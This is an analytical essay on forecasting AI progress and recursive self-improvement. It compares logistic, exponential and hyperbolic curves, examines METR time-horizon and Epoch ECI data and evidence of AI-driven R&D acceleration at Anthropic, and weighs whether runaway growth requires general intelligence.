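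A logistic curve's percentage growth rate is below the matching exponential's by the fraction A/K, where A is the current level and K is the ceiling. If growth began far below the ceiling, the logistic's level is below the exponential's by the same fraction. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, the growth rate and the level are each only 1 per cent below the exponential's. The table applies this to a quantity that at first doubles every four months.

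| Share of the ceiling reached | Doubling time at the current growth rate | Time until half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 4.04 months | 26.5 months |
| 10 per cent | 4.4 months | 12.7 months |
| 25 per cent | 5.3 months | 6.3 months |
| 50 per cent | 8 months | – |

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis posted on LessWrong, estimates that METR's time horizons double every 4.3 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.7 to 5.1. At 1 per cent of its ceiling, a logistic curve has a doubling time about a day longer than the exponential's, and no measure of AI is precise enough to detect that difference. Growth would have to slow by about 16 per cent for the doubling time to reach 5.1 months, the top of the interval. On a logistic curve, that happens when fewer than three doublings remain below the ceiling.

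The height of the ceiling is even harder to estimate. Suppose growth seems to have slowed by 5 per cent, give or take five percentage points. The ceiling is the current level divided by the slowdown, so it could be anywhere from ten times the current level to infinity. Once growth has slowed by half, the same margin of error puts the ceiling between 1.8 and 2.2 times the current level. In 1994, Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis fitted logistic curves to many simulated data sets with random errors. Their results give a rule of thumb that the fitted ceiling will be within about 20 per cent of the true one if the data cover at least half the curve and each measurement is accurate to about 10 per cent. Both calculations assume that the curve is logistic, which a forecaster doesn't know either.

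A logistic curve can fit a long record well and still give the wrong ceiling. In 1920, Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted one to more than a century of American census figures and put the ceiling at about 197 million people. The population passed that in the late 1960s and is now over 340 million.

### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot made the opposite mistake in *Science* in 1960. They fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population covering nearly two thousand years:

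N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The population becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, and they gave a margin of error of about five and a half years. They explained the pattern by cooperation: people who can communicate join forces against nature, so a larger population grows faster in percentage terms. The economist Michael Kremer later found much the same relationship over the past million years. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes his result, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size.

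| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For more than 30 years after the article appeared, the real population was larger than the formula predicted, but on the day the formula's prediction became infinite, the world had about 8.3 billion people. The growth rate had peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 per cent a year, and by 1980 it was below the rate the formula implied. Someone who compared only the totals would have thought the forecast was accurate, or even too low, for decades after growth began to slow.

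Population growth slowed because women had fewer children, not because people ran out of food or space. Women had about five children each on average in the early 1960s and have fewer than 2.3 today, as child deaths have fallen and schooling and contraception have spread. The hyperbola depended on a loop in which more people produced more technology, which supported more people. The second effect ended when richer families chose to have fewer children. Nothing in the earlier record showed that this would happen, and the margin of five and a half years covered only errors in fitting a hyperbola, not the chance that growth would stop being hyperbolic.

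### How the scale changes the shape

The Elo chess ratings in Felten's post for Princeton CITP rise in an almost perfectly straight line for over 30 years. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so this line represents exponential growth in playing strength.

A player rated 100 points above another should win 64 per cent of the time, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so a 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one. If a program gained 50 points a year for 32 years, its rating would rise by 1,600 points in a straight line, while its odds against a fixed opponent would rise 10,000-fold, doubling every 2.4 years. Both scales are valid, but neither measures how much a better system speeds up the research that improves it, which is what matters for self-improvement.

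Singular growth is still singular when measured on a logarithmic scale, whereas exponential growth becomes linear. Ord shows more generally that if neither of two measures can grow without limit unless the other does too, growth that is singular on one is also singular on the other.

The proviso fails when one of the measures has a maximum. Ord's example is the average time between a system's failures. Suppose a system completes 90 per cent of its tasks correctly and improves by two percentage points a year. The average number of tasks per failure starts at 10, rises to 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50 over the next four years, and is infinite after five years. This average grows hyperbolically to a singularity, even though reliability has only risen steadily to 100 per cent.

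Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. A system with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of tasks in METR's tests, at any length, without failing, but it might still be unable to keep learning on the job or come up with original ideas.

### METR's time horizons

To calculate a horizon, METR gives an AI system many tasks, typically about eight times each, and compares the results with how long the tasks take skilled people. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the chance of success:

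p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the system's horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 per cent. The formula is an S-curve, but it describes how success varies with task length, not progress over time.

The pace of progress depends on the period and on the tests. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks in January, gives these figures:

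| Models included | Doubling time | Equivalent growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 17-fold |

Growth has been faster in recent years, which could mean that it is super-exponential or that it jumped to a faster exponential around 2024. Part of the difference comes from new test tasks, which made the trend steeper by lowering the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raising GPT-5's by 55 per cent. In a METR note on the measure's limits (2026), one of the researchers behind it warned that many people overstate its precision and that a horizon is not the length of time an AI system can work independently.

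ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time barely changes because an error that affects every model equally moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grew with task length would change the slope, which could happen if METR had recruited more skilled people to time the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

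Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found roughly this kind of error in the time-horizon scale. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he estimated how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Leading models' horizons passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so they probably overstate how fast AI improved in those years. The error is less likely to account for the rapid growth since then.

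The LessWrong reanalysis fitted four curves to the newer data: an exponential, two super-exponentials and one that levels off. All four fit the past about equally well, but they gave very different dates for when AI would have an even chance of completing tasks that take a person a month, or tasks that take 125 years, which some forecasters associate with fully automated programming.

| Shape of the trend | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
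|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Super-exponential (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Super-exponential (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The analyst also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimated date stayed where the starting assumptions had put it, so the data contained no information about it. A commenter suggested that adding models from before 2024 would rule out some of the shapes, but doing so barely changed how well the four shapes fitted.

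The best models are also hard to measure with the existing tests. METR warned on its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had in May 2026, just as the best models were reaching that length. In reply to the reanalysis, a statistician who works with METR wrote that people had been timed completing only about five of the 30 longest tasks. The times for the rest were estimates, which are much less accurate.

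METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks in November. The new report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. The models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, who considered none of the tests useful.

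Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the exponential trend in METR's tests does not hold for ordinary work. He cites OpenAI's internal data on the length of real research tasks that its models complete 80 per cent of the time. That length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. The data cover only four months at one company, and people may give better models messier work, which would hide some of the improvement. But research is mostly messy work, so these data are at least as relevant to self-improvement as METR's tests.

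### A plateau predicted too early

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) used METR's data to argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth might already be levelling off. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where absolute growth is fastest, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. The logistic curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

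The comparison favours the logistic curve for reasons unrelated to how AI will progress. The logistic has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising squared errors in minutes, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Squaring errors in minutes gives almost all the weight to the latest models, which have the longest horizons. A 10 per cent error on a 160-minute horizon adds 256 to the squared error, while predicting zero for a five-minute horizon adds only 25. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and said they were offering a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast.

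The forecast failed almost immediately. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR estimated at the time that the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of roughly an hour and a half to two hours, so the fitted ceiling must have been between three and four hours. METR later estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the same month as the paper.

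Their second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic ability of language models and another for the step-by-step reasoning that developers began to train into them in 2024. They proved that multiplying several staggered S-curves gives growth that looks exponential at first, slows as each component levels off, and stops after the last one does. Further growth would then need a new breakthrough. The fitted curves have inflection points in November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026, and began to diverge from it at about the time that METR's tests became unreliable for the best models. The November results count against an immediate plateau on tasks with checkable answers, but they cover only a few months. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a later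 version of the paper presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, has a more confident title but makes the same central argument.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the first forecast at the top of a list of plateaus that experts predicted too early. Energy forecasters, for instance, predicted year after year that solar power's growth would soon level off. The post accepts that all exponential growth eventually stops, but argues that people who expect it to stop soon should say why. For a trend that nobody understands, it suggests assuming that the trend will continue for about as long as it already has. If AI's rapid progress began in 2019 and has lasted seven years, the chance of it ending within the next two would be 2/(7 + 2), or 22 per cent.

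This rule is sensitive to the starting date. If the relevant trend is the faster one that began in 2024, the same formula gives a chance of about 45 per cent. The rule is also meant for cases where forecasters know nothing else about a trend, but they do know something about what has driven AI's progress, including how much of it came from company spending.

### A second measure

Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also began to rise faster in 2024, gaining roughly 15 points a year after April, about 90 per cent faster than before. The rate has changed little since. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year.

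Steady gains in ECI points are linear growth, whereas METR's horizons grew exponentially over the same period. The two results are compatible because ECI points, like IQ points, have no natural size, so a fixed gain in points can correspond to a fixed percentage gain in the horizon. Neither series shows the slowdown expected near a ceiling. The ECI also shows no further acceleration after the change in 2024, which fits a single jump to a faster pace better than steadily accelerating growth. The agreement between the two measures about 2024 is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both rely mainly on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and developers had just found a much better way to train models on such tasks.

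### Investment and self-improvement

Even a clear exponential would not show that AI was improving itself, because rising investment can produce the same curve. Genewein and colleagues divide the growth in effective computing power into three parts. Each year, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together, these produce 11-fold growth a year, or a doubling every 3.4 months. If spending stopped rising and the other two rates held, growth would fall to 4.5-fold a year, or a doubling every 5.5 months.

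Spending can't keep rising at that rate for long, because five more years would multiply it by nearly 100. The resulting slowdown would look like the bend in an S-curve, but growth would continue at a slower exponential rate rather than approach a ceiling. Growth could slow further if better algorithms require ever larger experiments. A burst of investment could also look like the start of an intelligence explosion.

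One way to distinguish the two curves is to check whether progress has accelerated more than investment. METR tried this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, but called that figure very uncertain. METR also warned that progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up.

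Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the old rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Even with the unreleased models, one year of data cannot show whether the pace has doubled and will stay there or will keep rising, as it would if the loop were sustaining itself.

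Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 per cent. Research also uses computing power for experiments, which METR's point about training does not cover. He uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If AI doubled effective labour and Anthropic also doubled its research computing power, the pace would double. The extra labour alone would raise it by 46 per cent, and the extra computing power alone by 37 per cent. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up after allowing for the growth in research computing power.

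He also argues that AI had made Anthropic's researchers more productive, which gave the company a strong reason to buy more computing power. Some of that growth would then be an indirect effect of AI. It still depends on someone paying for the machines, so it could not continue for long after spending levelled off. Better algorithms, by contrast, could keep improving research on the computers a company already had.

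Even a precise measurement of the loop today would not show which curve AI will follow in the long run. Whether growth is singular depends on how the speed of improvement changes at every higher level of capability, and Ord points out that stronger growth over one range can make up for weak growth over another. He treats evidence that the loop is accelerating now as some evidence for an explosion, but recommends also tracking how the loop's strength changes and how far developers can shorten each generation.

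## Whether runaway growth requires general intelligence

In his 2017 essay, Chollet argued that all intelligence is specialised to particular problems and surroundings, and concluded partly from this that there would be no intelligence explosion. The inference fails as stated, because designing AI systems is itself a particular problem. A system that could only design AI systems could still design a better version of itself, and that version could do the same.

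Specialisation doesn't limit how good a system can become at its speciality either. Chess programs play far better than any person but can do nothing else. If Goldfeder and colleagues are right that a specialist should beat a generalist with the same computing power, an AI that did only AI research might be better at recursive self-improvement than one with a person's range of abilities.

Chollet could reply that AI research is broad. It includes mathematics, programming, chip design and deciding which questions are worth asking, so a system that could do all of it would already be fairly general. He could also argue that an AI researcher's surroundings, such as the computers it needs for experiments, would hold it back, but this reply is weaker because his argument from bottlenecks applies to general systems too. How much the breadth of AI research helps Chollet depends on what happens when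 AI can do only part of the work.

### A loop that needs only narrow skills

Cunningham and colleagues divide AI capabilities into narrow ones, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which matter in the wider economy. Better algorithms may raise both, but only the narrow capabilities feed back into research. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration therefore counts only narrow capabilities but is otherwise unchanged, so the loop would be just as strong if the system were very bad at running a business. They find such a loop plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. They acknowledge that the division is a strong simplification, since the skills that improve algorithms probably include much of mathematics and programming.

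Runaway growth doesn't require AI to master every task in AI research either. In Tadepalli's model, only people can ever do some of the tasks, but runaway growth is still possible if the share of these tasks shrinks fast enough and AI labour becomes efficient fast enough. An AI that specialises in AI research would therefore have to keep learning to do more of the field's tasks, even if it never learned anything outside the field.

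### Growth spurts

A loop can also start well and then stall. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, an AI system depends on two processes, and AI can improve only the second. Their computing costs add up, so overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose A starts at 1 and the second process accounts for 90 per cent of the cost, so that 1/A₁ is 0.1 and 1/A₂ is 0.9. Doubling A₂ cuts the total cost to 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55, which raises A to 1.82. Further improvements bring less and less.

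| Improvement in the second process | A, if that process starts with 90 per cent of the cost | A, if it starts with 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.82 | 1.33 |
| 10-fold | 5.26 | 1.82 |
| 100-fold | 9.17 | 1.98 |
| 1,000-fold | 9.91 | 2.00 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 2 |

Growth can accelerate before it stalls. Suppose the second process improves at a percentage rate proportional to A, because greater efficiency lets the same computers run more AI researchers. The equation for A then becomes

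dA/dt = kA²(1 − A/A₁)

which is hyperbolic growth under a ceiling of A₁. With a ceiling of 10, the percentage growth rate nearly triples by the time A reaches 5, is back to its starting value when A reaches 9, and then dies away. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt".

Here specialisation does produce an S-curve, and the process that AI cannot improve determines its height. But this limit lasts only as long as AI cannot improve that process. Chollet's conclusion therefore requires both that AI is specialised and that some essential part of AI research stays beyond its abilities.

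The same arithmetic applied when AlphaEvolve sped up one calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models. Even if that calculation had taken no time, training would have been only about 5 per cent shorter. Some processes also have low limits on how far they can be improved. If the code that runs calculations on a chip is already half as efficient as it could possibly be, its efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model, where checking takes many.

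### Whether the gains would spread

Good's prediction that machines would surpass people in every intellectual activity depends on generality, because gains in AI research would have to carry over to science, business and politics.

For broad capabilities to accelerate, algorithmic progress must accelerate by enough to outweigh any decline in the share of each gain that carries over to them. For example, if each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by 15 per cent, and the share that carries over falls by 10 per cent, broad capabilities still accelerate slightly. If the share falls by 20 per cent per doubling, their growth slows. After ten doublings in that case, efficiency would be growing four times as fast as at the start, and broad capabilities less than half as fast.

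Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data could cause such a decline. Toby Ord gives a related reason in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Performance might level off regardless of computing power in areas where a computer cannot check the answers, such as most of politics and much of business. So even if efficiency became infinite on some date in a model, the AI might still be worse than people at important tasks afterwards.

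Economic evidence so far is consistent with limited carry-over. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. But slow adoption could explain this just as well as narrow ability, and much of that period came before the best AI agents.

Breadth could also strengthen the loop itself, because an AI that is useful across the economy earns revenue that buys chips and data for the next one. A fuller version of Cunningham and colleagues' model combines this revenue loop with the loop through algorithms, and growth can accelerate even if neither loop would be strong enough alone. A narrow system would earn less and have to rely more on software improvements. Investors still pay for most of AI companies' spending, so the revenue loop depends partly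 on future systems being more broadly useful.

### General minds that do not accelerate

General intelligence does not imply runaway growth either. Human intelligence may be as general as Yudkowsky or even Deutsch believes, but people have never redesigned their own brains.

Developers can edit and copy an AI model, so the human case is only weak evidence that a general AI would fail to improve itself. But the ability to edit and copy isn't enough for runaway growth. If λ/β were below 1, even perfectly general AI researchers running on a fixed stock of computers would take longer to achieve each doubling of efficiency than the last.

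Generality makes one kind of stall less likely. A system that could work on either process in the growth-spurt example could switch to the first one when it became the bottleneck. It might still run out of computers or good ideas, which generality alone would not supply.

### How general AI systems are now

Leading AI models are far broader than chess programs, since a single model can write code, summarise a contract and solve a physics problem. Researchers have tried to measure this breadth by looking for an equivalent of the g factor, treating AI models as test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, compared with the usual 40 to 60 per cent for people. Newer models tend to be better at everything, which inflates the figure. Removing the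 trend over time lowered it to 77 per cent.

Larger samples give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac in which the figure was about 66 per cent.

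A common factor is no better a measure of breadth in machines than in people. If a company trains a model with more computing power and data on every subject, the model's scores will rise together even if learning one subject doesn't help with another. Many benchmarks also measure the same thing, according to the study of 156 models.

Krakauer thinks the common factor is weakening as AI models specialise. On four benchmarks, it explained 92 per cent of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among four released from September 2024, when companies began to train models to reason step by step. He acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a change. He also found that after he subtracted the common factor from the five-benchmark scores, most pairs of benchmarks correlated negatively, and the average correlation was −0.24.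 But subtracting a common factor from five similar tests would produce an average of about −0.25 anyway, because the scores left over for each model must add up to roughly zero.

Training experiments are more relevant because they directly test whether getting better at one subject helps with others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two openly available models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on 48,000 mathematics problems, rewarding them for correct answers. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks the training helped one model and harmed the other. Adding 5,000 programming problems made Qwen better at programming, but not at every task.

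Cheng and colleagues suggest that training mostly changes which strategies a model prefers. They compared 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after Qwen's mathematics training, and the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three strategies, while the trained model always used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible answers. Such a preference helps on questions the strategy can solve, but does harm when it keeps the model from using the strategy a question needs. About 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers, though the original model might have used it if given more attempts.

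Three studies from 2025 also found that transfer was patchy:

- **Mathematics and programming.** *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training improved puzzle-solving but often made programming worse. Programming training helped a model that already followed instructions with most other tasks, but it harmed a less finished version, partly because that version picked up rigid habits of formatting.
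- **Familiar and unfamiliar subjects.** *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, programming and science gained from training in other subjects. Logic, simulation and work with tables gained little, and the hardest tasks gained almost nothing.
- **Types of reasoning.** *Breaking Barriers* (2025) measured how differently models reason in different fields, on a scale where zero means identically. Mathematics and programming were 0.18 apart, while programming and subjects that depend heavily on knowledge were 0.69 apart. Larger models did not transfer their gains any better.

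These results count against the idea that practising mathematics improves a single reasoning ability that a model uses for everything. They fit Yudkowsky's idea that tasks share hidden work, but suggest that the sharing is uneven and hard to predict. They are weaker evidence about the leading commercial models, which are much larger and train on many subjects at once. The experiments also measure only what one more round of training adds, not what the model could already do. Companies can still make a model broad by training it on each subject separately, if they have suitable data and a way to score the answers.

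The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel call the resulting pattern "strange intelligence" in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others, and to make mistakes that few people would make. For example, changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make an image-recognition program mislabel it. Experiments reported in 2019 suggested that such programs were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that people don't notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that people lack general intelligence.

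They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and argue that reducing it to one number requires choosing arbitrary weights for the goals. Without a single scale, it makes no sense to claim that intelligence as a whole is growing exponentially. Their objection doesn't apply to the narrow loop, because algorithmic efficiency on a fixed task and the time a piece of research takes can each be measured on a single scale.

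Whether runaway growth requires general intelligence also affects which warning signs to look for. If AI's abilities stay uneven, it may never resemble a person overall. Someone who waits for human-like generality before worrying about self-improvement could miss a loop driven by a system that excels at AI research but fails at simple everyday tasks.

### Four combinations

Because neither question settles the other, four combinations are possible. "General" and "specialised" in the table describe the abilities of AI systems.

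| AI ability | Growth | What would happen | Who comes closest to this view |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Accelerates | AI soon far outstrips people in science, business and politics as well as AI research | Good and Yudkowsky |
| General | Levels off | AI can do whatever people can, perhaps faster, but understands nothing that people could not | Deutsch |
| Specialised | Accelerates | AI research, programming and mathematics race ahead of fields where answers are hard to check | Cunningham and colleagues, as a near-term possibility |
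| Specialised | Levels off | AI provides excellent tools, each of which improves until it meets a bottleneck | Chollet in 2017 |

Deutsch fits his row of the table imperfectly, because he expects a limit on what any mind can understand and does not predict how fast machines will become. Cunningham and colleagues think that self-sustaining acceleration is likelier in narrow capabilities than in broad ones in the near term, but they roughly calculate that the feedback loop is too weak to sustain it. If such acceleration did occur, they would expect solutions to old problems in mathematics and perhaps new materials from computational chemistry, but slow progress in messier fields.

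AI could also move from one row to another. A narrow acceleration would level off if it turned out to be a growth spurt. But a system optimizing only for higher benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use. Cunningham and colleagues give this as one way narrow progress could quickly become broad.
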